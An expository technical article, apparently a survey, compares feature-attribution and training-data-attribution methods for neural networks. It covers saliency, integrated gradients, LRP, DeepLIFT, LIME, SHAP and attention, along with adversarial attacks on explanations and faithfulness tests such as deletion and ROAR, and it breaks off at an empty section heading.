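# Explaining neural network predictions by input features and by training examples: faithfulness under adversarial inputs

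## Two kinds of explanation and two kinds of attack

A neural network that classifies images computes a score for each class from the numbers in a picture and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, often millions of them, which are set by training on labelled examples. Nobody can tell from the weights alone why the network made a particular prediction, so researchers have built methods that explain one prediction at a time. Feature attribution scores each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) by its contribution to the prediction. Training-data attribution scores the training examples by their effect on the prediction and cites the highest-scoring ones. An attacker can change either kind of explanation, or the prediction itself, by altering the input too slightly for a person to see. Researchers still disagree about how much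 that matters.

An example from *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) shows the difference between the two kinds of explanation. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou retrained only the last layer of a pretrained image network on 1,000 flower photographs to tell roses from sunflowers, and it reached 97.5% accuracy on validation images. The network correctly classified one photograph as a sunflower. A saliency map, the usual form of feature attribution for images, would explain this prediction with a heatmap that is brightest over the pixels that matter most to the score, such as those along the petals. Training-data attribution instead produced three training images of sunflowers and yellow petals that resemble the photograph.

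The heatmap is a claim about which parts of the input drove the finished model's score, while the three images are a claim about which training examples taught the model to give that answer. Koh and Liang (2017) drew this contrast in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, which applied a tool from classical statistics to modern networks. Earlier work had explained predictions in terms of a fixed model. Koh and Liang wanted to explain where the model came from, so they asked what it would predict if it had never seen a given training example. Either claim can be right while the other is wrong. For example, the network may well depend on the petals even if the three images had almost no effect on it.

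### Scores, gradients and small changes

Most methods explain the raw score for a class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Suppose the flower network gives "sunflower" a score of 2 and "rose" a score of 0. The usual conversion, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which makes the probability of "sunflower" 0.88. If the rose score falls to −1, that probability rises to 0.95, though the sunflower score has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which introduced saliency maps for deep networks, used the raw score to generate images typical of a class, because a high probability can come from low scores for the other classes.

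Their map uses the gradient of the score with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score changes as that value changes. If raising a pixel by one step raises the score by 0.02, the gradient there is 0.02. A large gradient, positive or negative, means that a small change to the pixel has a large effect on the score. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes such a pixel as one the network is "looking at", which is a stronger claim than a gradient can support.

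Training-data attribution instead uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The loss measures how badly the network does on one labelled example, and is typically the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right class. For the sunflower above, the loss is 0.13; had the label been "rose", it would have been 2.13. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss, and the gradient shows how each weight affects the loss. If the gradients for the sunflower photograph and a training image point in similar directions, a training step on that image also lowers the loss on the photograph. Some methods score training examples by this similarity alone. An influence function also accounts for how some changes to the weights raise the loss on the rest of the training set more than others. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence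 Functions* (2020) interprets a positive score as meaning that the model would probably be less confident in its prediction without the training example, and a negative score as meaning that it would probably be more confident.

The two kinds of explanation differ more in what they attribute a prediction to than in their mathematics. Zhang, Han and colleagues argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that both use the same three techniques: altering input features or training examples and observing how the output changes, taking gradients, and fitting a simple linear model to the neural network.

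How closely a training example resembles an input is a poor guide to how much it influenced the model's prediction. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that both recognised a certain photograph of a fish. One was a support vector machine, a simpler kind of model, which here compared raw pixels. Training images far from the photograph in pixel values had almost no influence on its prediction. The other was a deep network, where influence depended much less on pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images were pictures of dogs.

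Each layer of a deep network converts an input into a new list of numbers, called its embedding. Two pictures can have similar pixels but very different embeddings. In another experiment, Koh and Liang altered training images invisibly. The changes moved the images by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, measured in pixels, but by about as much as the corresponding average distance in the network's last embedding.

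Researchers define a small change by limiting its norm, a measure of its overall size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so under an L-infinity limit of 8, a pixel at 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other pixel can also change by up to 8. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If one pixel goes up by 3 and another down by 4, the L-infinity norm is 4 and the L2 norm is 5. For an input of two numbers, the permitted region is a square under L-infinity and a circle under L2, as Noppel (2026) illustrates in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*.

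The choice of norm matters a good deal in large images. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Shifting every value by 8 gives an L2 norm of about 3,100 and an L-infinity norm of 8. Changing one value from 0 to 255 gives 255 under both norms, which is a much smaller L2 norm but far exceeds an L-infinity limit of 8. Neither norm measures what a person would notice, though an L-infinity limit of 8 generally keeps changes to photographs hard to see.

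### Faithful, plausible, stable

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes or what it learned from. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made the standard case for distinguishing the two. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

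An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. An imaginary system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users quickly do better with the system because nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. People can't judge faithfulness by eye either; if they already understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested indirectly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it "an open validation problem" because different tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since an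 explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

Part of the difficulty is that "the evidence the model uses" has more than one meaning. Consider a toy model with the score 3*a* + *b*, where the input *a* is 0 and the input *b* is 5. A small change to *a* moves the score three times as much as the same change to *b*, so *a* has the larger gradient. But *b* supplies the whole score of 5, which would fall to 0 if *b* were set to 0, while *a* is already 0 and contributes nothing. Both rankings are correct, the first for sensitivity and the second for contribution, and a test built for one can fail a method that gets the other right. Contribution also depends on what replaces a deleted input. Zero is an obvious choice in this example, but it is less obvious what should replace the petals in a photograph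 of a flower.

The most direct sense of a training example's influence is the leave-one-out effect, which is measured by retraining the model without that example and seeing how the prediction changes. Koh and Liang call doing this for every example "prohibitively slow", so they estimate the effect with influence functions. The leave-one-out effect can also miss the influence of duplicates. If the training set contains two copies of the same sunflower, removing either one changes very little because the other remains, even if removing both would change the prediction. Zhang and colleagues describe alternatives that average an example's effect over many subsets of the training set, or add up its effect step by step during training. These methods capture different senses of "taught the model", and they can select different examples.

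Stability is a separate property again: how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, collected the formulas in use. Write $E(x)$ for the explanation of input $x$. A common measure takes the worst case among all inputs $x'$ within a distance $r$ of $x$:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\ \|E(x')-E(x)\|$$

A small value means a stable explanation. Some other versions divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, which also penalises sudden jumps between very close inputs. Others replace the maximum over nearby inputs with an average, which is more suitable when the concern is ordinary noise instead of an adversary.

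A method that returned the same heatmap for every photograph would be perfectly stable but useless for explaining the model. Researchers disagree about whether an unstable explanation must be unfaithful, because if a model's behavior changes quickly from one input to the next, a faithful explanation may have to change quickly too.

### Keeping the class or changing it

The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes altering the input as the most common attack on explanations of an image classifier's predictions. Attackers can also tamper with the training data or the model, but altering the input leaves the model unchanged, so any change in the explanation comes from the input alone.

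A label-preserving attack makes a small change to an input that alters the explanation and leaves the predicted class the same. Ghorbani and colleagues, who introduced such attacks and tried them on both kinds of explanation, write the attacker's task as

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(E(x),\,E(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and the same predicted class,}$$

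where $\delta$ is the change to the input, $\varepsilon$ its size limit and $D$ a measure of how different two explanations are. Their motivating case is medical. A model correctly classes a pathology image as malignant, and a doctor uses the heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. An attacker who can alter the image moves the bright region somewhere else. The diagnosis on the screen is still right, so nothing looks amiss, and the needle goes to the wrong place.

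That case is hypothetical, and it requires an attacker with access to the image and a reason to harm the patient. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) describes a more ordinary case, in which a model correctly rejects a loan application but the explanation gives the wrong reasons, so the applicant tries to fix the wrong thing.

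A label-changing attack alters an input slightly so that the model predicts another class. For example, someone who wants to post banned pictures might alter them until they pass the filter. Vadillo and colleagues point out that nobody has time to study an explanation during mass content filtering or when a self-driving car reads a traffic sign, so the attacker only needs to change the predicted class.

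When a person reviews the decision, the explanation also becomes a target. Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK*, a systematic survey of such attacks, distinguishes attackers who ignore the explanation, those who keep it unchanged to hide the tampering, and those who change it along with the class. According to Vadillo and colleagues' analysis, almost anything will get past a layperson, but an expert will notice a wrong answer unless the input is ambiguous. In a photograph of two objects, for example, a heatmap on the less prominent one makes the wrong class look reasonable.

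Evidence about one type of attack doesn't carry over to the other. If an attack changes the predicted class from "dog" to "cat", the explanation should change too, because it now has to explain why the model answered "cat". After a label-preserving attack, there is no obvious reason for the explanation to change. According to *EnsembleSHAP* (2026), a paper on attribution with provable guarantees, theoretical work on robust feature attribution deals largely with label-preserving attacks.

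Attacks differ in what the attacker must know. A white-box attacker, the strongest kind, has the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients and follow them. To target a particular explanation, the attacker also needs to know which method produces it. Changing which training examples an influence function returns also requires access to the training examples, because the function's formula includes their gradients. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals. *eXIAA* (2025) argues that attacks on explanations have received too little attention because most of them require access to the model and many successive steps, and it presents a black-box attack with lighter requirements. Vadillo and colleagues note that explanations can also help the attacker, since a system that shows which features matter most also shows which ones to alter.

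### Measuring how far an explanation moved

Most attack studies report one or both of two numbers. Each starts by ranking the items, whether pixels or training examples, from most to least important, before and after the attack. Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole rankings. With $n$ items and no ties, let $d_i$ be the number of places that item $i$ has moved; then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

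It is 1 when the two orders are the same, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Top-*k* overlap counts how many of the *k* highest-ranked items are still in the top *k* afterwards.

Take five training images that rank A, B, C, D, E before the attack, and suppose that the explanation cites the top two.

| Order after the attack | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap |
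|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 1.0 | 2 of 2 |
| B, A, E, D, C | 0.5 | 2 of 2 |
| C, B, A, E, D | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |
| C, D, A, B, E | 0.2 | 0 of 2 |
| E, D, C, B, A | −1.0 | 0 of 2 |

In the second row, A has dropped from first place to second and D hasn't moved. The squared moves are 1, 1, 4, 0 and 4, which add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. The third row has the same correlation, but one of the two cited images has been replaced. In the fourth row both have been replaced, and the correlation is still positive. Correlation and overlap can differ much more with 1,000 training images, where an attack could replace all three cited images and barely change the overall ranking. Overlap is the more relevant measure for a reader who sees only the citations.

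Both measures compare one explanation with another, so a low value shows that the explanation changed but not which of the two, if either, was faithful. They also ignore where pixels lie. If a thin bright line in a heatmap shifts sideways by one pixel, the overlap can drop sharply even though the map looks almost the same to a viewer. Ghorbani and colleagues tried a third measure for heatmaps, the distance that the map's centre of mass moves, and found that it tracked the change people perceive better than rank correlation or top-*k* overlap did.

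## How methods score the features of an input

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan describe a network with a single input in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Its output is

$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x).$$

Suppose a function's output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$, the gradient is 0 because a small change to $x$ doesn't change the output. But if $x$ were 0, the output would be 0, so $x$ accounts for the full output of 1. The right score for $x$ is therefore 0 if the score measures sensitivity, and 1 if it measures contribution compared with an input of 0.

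Sundararajan and colleagues count the 0 as a failure, and it is one if the score is meant to measure contribution. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call scores that measure sensitivity "local attribution" and scores that measure contribution "global attribution". The flattening is called saturation.

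Most methods involve further choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods whose scores are meant to add up to the prediction or a change in it. The survey sorts these choices into five kinds: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to take from the reference to the input, which altered inputs to sample, and which rule passes credit back through the network. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method is free of assumptions, so a heatmap means little unless its author states them.

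### Gradients at the input

The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues needs one forward pass to compute the class score and one backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer to compute the gradients for all the pixels at once. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute values of these gradients and keep the largest, so gradients of −0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 give a score of 0.05. Without signs, the map can't distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, so Ancona and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

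The plain gradient needs no reference input, but it only describes how the score responds to very small changes in the input. Some variants average the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation discards negative values in the backward pass at each ReLU, the common network unit that computes $\max(0,z)$. This can hide a feature that lowers the score.

Grad-CAM works at a chosen layer of an image network, usually the last convolutional one. That layer produces a stack of small grids, each recording how strongly some pattern appears at each location. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid, adds the grids together using these averages as weights, sets negative totals to 0 and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The resulting heatmap shows which regions contain patterns, detected at that layer, that raise the score. If the grid is 7 by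 7 and the image is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the heatmap is coarse.

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient for each feature by the feature's value. Ancona and colleagues trace it to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). For a linear model it gives each feature's exact contribution, as Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) note in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. In the earlier toy model with score 3*a* + *b*, where *a* is 0 and *b* is 5, it gives *a* a score of 0 and *b* a score of 5. The method in effect compares the input with an all-zero input and assumes the gradient is constant between them. That assumption fails in the saturated example at $x=2$, where the method gives $x$ a score of 2 × 0 = 0.

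The score can also jump when the input and output barely change. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a unit that computes $\max(0,x-10)$. At $x=9.99$ the output and the score are both 0. At $x=10.01$ the output is only 0.01, but the gradient is 1, so the score is 10.01.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

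Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to measure contribution even where the gradient at the input is 0. The method starts from a baseline input $\bar x$, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in output.

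The scores always add up to the change in output, a property known as completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=f(x)-f(\bar x).$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path, where the rates of change add up to the total change. Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. With five points in the example, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradient is 1 at two of them and the score is 0.8. With 25 points, the score is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the total change and using more points if they don't.

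The score depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the example is 0.5, $x$ scores 0.5. If it is 3, $x$ scores 0, because $f(3)$ and $f(2)$ are both 1. Sarpong and Commey use the function $x_1x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1, to show that the baseline can also change how credit is divided between inputs. From a baseline of (0, 0), each input scores 0.5. From (1, 0), the first input scores 0 and the second scores 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value.

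For a real network, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero for the class and contains no signal of its own, such as a black image for pictures or an all-zero embedding for text. A near-zero score isn't enough by itself. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope slightly so that its score for "elephant" is exactly zero, but an explanation that used it as the baseline could pick up artefacts of the altered photograph.

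With a black image as the baseline, any pixel that is already black scores 0, because $x_i-\bar x_i$ is 0, however the network uses that pixel. The pixels of a black beetle would score 0 even if the network relied on them to recognise it. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred copy or the average training image. These alternatives mostly shift the problem to other pixels. For example, blurring hardly changes a patch of clear sky, so the patch scores close to 0 when the baseline is a blurred copy.

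Expected gradients averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the data. The scores then add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over those baselines. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which documents software for these methods, describes a similar average for DeepLIFT. In the saturated example, if half the baselines are 0 and half are 3, the average score is 0.5. The user still has to choose which data to draw the baselines from, and using patients from one hospital could produce different scores than using patients from another.

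The path from the baseline to the input is also a choice. Every smooth path between the same two points gives the same total attribution, but different paths can divide it differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line, claiming that it is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later papers gave counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four other sets of conditions and prove that, within a given class of methods, only integrated gradients satisfies each set. These results strengthen the case for the formula, but they take the baseline as given.

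### Passing credit back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share in the same way, layer by layer, down to the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and defines it by a conservation law, which requires the shares in every layer to add up to the score. Many ways of dividing the score obey that law, and some are poor explanations. In one of the paper's examples, every input's share has the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against it.

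Their more useful rule divides a unit's share, or relevance, in proportion to what each lower unit sent it:

$$R_i=\sum_k\frac{a_iw_{ik}}{\sum_h a_hw_{hk}}\,R_k.$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the layer above, and $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$. Suppose a unit with relevance 6 received 4 from one unit and −1 from another. The total is 3, so the lower units get relevance 6 × 4/3 = 8 and 6 × (−1/3) = −2. The variant that Dombrowski and colleagues use for most layers counts only positive weights. If the −1 came through a negative weight, the lower units get 6 and 0 instead. The relevance adds up to 6 under both rules, but only the first gives a negative score, which indicates evidence against the prediction.

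The formula becomes unstable when its denominator is near 0, so a common version, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator. Ancona and colleagues proved that in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, the ε-rule gives the same scores as gradient × input. It therefore gives 0 in the saturated example, where the constant 1 in the formula absorbs all the relevance.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. Its Rescale rule replaces the gradient at each nonlinear unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the saturated example with a reference of 0, as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $1-x$ falls from 1 to −1 and $\max(0,1-x)$ falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is −1/−2 = 0.5, whereas the gradient would have been 0. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the score is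 0.5 × 2 = 1. DeepLIFT computes this score with one backward pass and a forward pass on the reference.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule often approximates integrated gradients well, though Ancona and colleagues found that the two diverged on recurrent networks, which multiply signals together. Integrated gradients' advantage over gradient × input also varies. When Shrikumar and colleagues erased pixels to turn one handwritten digit into another, the two methods did about equally well, and they concluded that saturation was uncommon on that dataset.

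Rules that work layer by layer can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

$$\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1)-1-\max(0,x_2)\big)$$

$$\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1)-\max(0,x_2)\big)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input. At $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, with a reference of zeros, DeepLIFT scores the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in the upper network but 2 and −1 in the lower one. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. One table in Sarpong and Commey's survey lists the Rescale rule as immune to this kind of disagreement, but a few lines of arithmetic confirm the counterexample. The difference in scores is a defect if the explanation is meant to show how outputs depend on inputs, but less clearly a defect if it is meant to show how the network computes those outputs.

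### Removing parts of the input

Perturbation methods change the input and observe how the output changes, so most of them work without access to the network's weights. Occlusion is the simplest. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered one portion of an image at a time and watched the classifier's output. The score of a patch is the original output minus the output with the patch covered, and each patch requires one forward pass. The score measures the effect of losing that patch while the rest of the image stays in place. It depends on the size of the patch and on what covers it. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the heatmap concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large.

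Occlusion can miss features when any one of them is enough to maintain the output. Shrikumar and colleagues use a two-input version of the saturated example, $1-\max(0,1-x_1-x_2)$, with both inputs equal to 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both score 0, although setting both to 0 would lower the output to 0. Similarly, the leave-one-out effect can miss the influence of duplicate training examples, because removing one copy leaves the other in place.

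LIME removes many parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide a text into words or an image into patches of similar pixels. They make thousands of copies with random parts deleted or greyed out, and run the model on each. Then they fit a linear formula $g$ that predicts the model's output from which parts are present, by minimising

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,$$

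where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ lists which parts it retains, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. They also limit the number of parts in the formula so that people can read it. The coefficients are the scores, and they describe how the presence of each part affects the output, on average, across the sampled region.

In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

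A linear formula over parts of the input can't explain every prediction. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", no selection of patches will explain why. Their method was also slow, taking about ten minutes in 2016 to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network.

LIME's scores also depend on how it weights the copies. In the two-input example, the four possible copies have both inputs present, only the first, only the second, or neither. With equal weights on all four, the linear fit gives each input a score of 0.5. If the copy with neither input gets a tenth of the weight of each of the others, each input scores about 0.15, and if that copy gets no weight, each input scores 0. A narrower sampling region brings LIME's scores closer to those of occlusion.

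SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders. With $d$ features in the set $N$, this gives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. In the two-input example, whichever input arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.5. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions within the class of linear explanations over present and absent features. The scores must add up to the output, missing features must get 0, and a feature's score must not fall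 when its effect on the model grows or stays the same in every combination.

That proof determines how to average but not what it means for a feature to be "known". Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known features. To compute it, they usually assume that the features are independent and fill in the missing ones from background data. When features are correlated, this can give different scores from conditioning on the known features. Suppose a model's output is simply $x_1$, which averages 0, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. For an input where both are 1, filling in values independently gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Conditioning gives each feature 0.5, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, even though the model never uses $x_2$.

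Researchers disagree about whether independent filling or conditioning is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour independent filling for almost all uses, because conditioning conflates association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditioning in risk management, because independent filling tests the model on combinations of features that never occur. Crediting a feature that the model does not use seems a worse error than testing the model on such combinations when the goal is to explain what the model computes.

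Computing exact Shapley values requires the network's output for every subset of features, which is over a million subsets for 20 features. Kernel SHAP samples subsets and fits LIME's linear formula with weights chosen so that the fit would recover the Shapley values exactly if it used every subset. Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values faster by passing DeepLIFT-style ratios back through the network.

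The table applies the methods to the two-input example, with a reference of zeros wherever one is needed.

| Method | Scores of the two inputs | Main choice | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | output to explain | one backward pass |
| Gradient × input | 0, 0 | where zero lies on each feature's scale | one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | baseline and path | 20–300 backward passes |
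| Relevance propagation, ε-rule | 0, 0 | redistribution rule | one backward pass |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.5, 0.5 | reference input | one backward pass |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0, 0 | patch and its replacement | one forward pass per patch |
| LIME | 0.15 or 0.5 each, with the weights above | sampling region and weights | thousands of forward passes |
| Exact SHAP | 0.5, 0.5 | background data | forward passes for all $2^d$ subsets |

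Methods that agree here can differ elsewhere. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients and Shapley values on the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from 0 to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

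### Attention weights

Attention weights are another candidate explanation for the predictions of transformers, the networks behind most language models. In each layer, a transformer updates the embedding of each word using a weighted average of vectors computed from the words in the text. The attention weights are the weights in that average, and they add up to 1. They show how one layer mixed information from different positions, and reading them takes no extra computation because the network already calculates them to make its prediction.

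A large attention weight does not always mean a large contribution to the prediction. If a layer gives a weight of 0.9 to a vector of length 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 to a vector of length 5, the contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5. Using attention weights as scores also requires choosing a layer and one of its several sets of weights, known as heads. After the first layer, the vector at each position already contains information from other words. Information can also bypass attention, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned about recurrent networks that use attention alongside a memory cell.

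Sarpong and Commey describe work showing that quite different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction, and a reply arguing that attention can be a plausible explanation without being the only one. They also describe two methods that combine information across layers. Attention rollout averages each layer's matrix of attention weights with the identity matrix, which represents the part of each vector that the layer passes on unchanged, and multiplies the results together. Relevance propagation for transformers passes the class score back through both the attention and the other parts of each layer, so it can account for computation that the attention weights leave out.

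## Whether feature scores match what the model uses

Nobody knows the correct feature scores for an ordinary network, so researchers check them indirectly. They delete the features that score highest, randomize the network's weights, or plant a cue that the network has to rely on. Any of these checks can pass a bad explanation or fail a good one.

### Deleting high-scoring features

A deletion test blanks out the highest-scoring features and measures how far the model's output falls. If a network gives "sunflower" a probability of 0.9 and blanking the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels lowers it to 0.3, the drop is 0.6. A large drop is evidence that the heatmap matches what the model uses. Researchers who work on text call this drop comprehensiveness. They also measure sufficiency, the drop when only the highest-scoring words are kept, where a small drop is better. Other versions delete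 features a few at a time and use the area under the resulting curve. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) used such curves to compare attributions for the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and its own method scored best in all 40 comparisons on two datasets.

A deletion test can mislead because the edited input is unlike anything in the training data. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) imagine a network that distinguishes cows from camels without using the sky. If someone paints the sky a single colour, the prediction may still change, because the network was not trained on such pictures. The sky would then score as important in a deletion test.

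Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their network classified 76.68% of test images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images evidently still contained much of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because they were so unlike its training images.

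*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires, as part of its definition of faithfulness, that the scores predict the effects of a family of edits and that the model's training covered those edits. Bhalla and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the network until erasing irrelevant regions of the input no longer affects its predictions, then explain the copy. That explanation applies to the original network only as far as the two networks agree.

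### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), deletes the top-scoring pixels from every training and test image and trains a new network from scratch on what remains. If the new network does much worse, the deleted pixels held information that the others lacked. The researchers first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the inputs in reverse, with the useless ones highest. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while they were deleting useless inputs, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless inputs were deleted.

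On all three datasets of real photographs, deleting the pixels chosen by the plain gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did less damage than deleting random pixels, at every level of deletion. These methods also did no better than an edge filter that doesn't use the network. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both compute gradients for noisy copies of the image; SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. The test needed considerable computation, with five networks trained on each of 540 altered datasets.

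Retraining also changes what the test measures. The new network may rely on different pixels from the old one, and if two regions hold the same information, deleting the one that the old network used does not lower the new network's accuracy. ROAR also rewards explanations for marking pixels that are informative about the label, whether or not the model uses them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) describes data with two random bits, where the label is a copy of the first. An explanation that always marks the first bit gets a perfect ROAR score, even for a model that uses the second.

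It also gives higher scores to certain shapes. Song and colleagues deleted random parts of bird photographs, chosen independently of any network, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle, and then retrained.

| Share of the image deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, one rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

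A network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't guess a large missing region, such as a head, in the same way. Blurring a heatmap adds no information about the model, but it makes the deleted regions more compact, and it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so part of their lead may come from the shape of the regions they delete.

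### Deletion tests on language models

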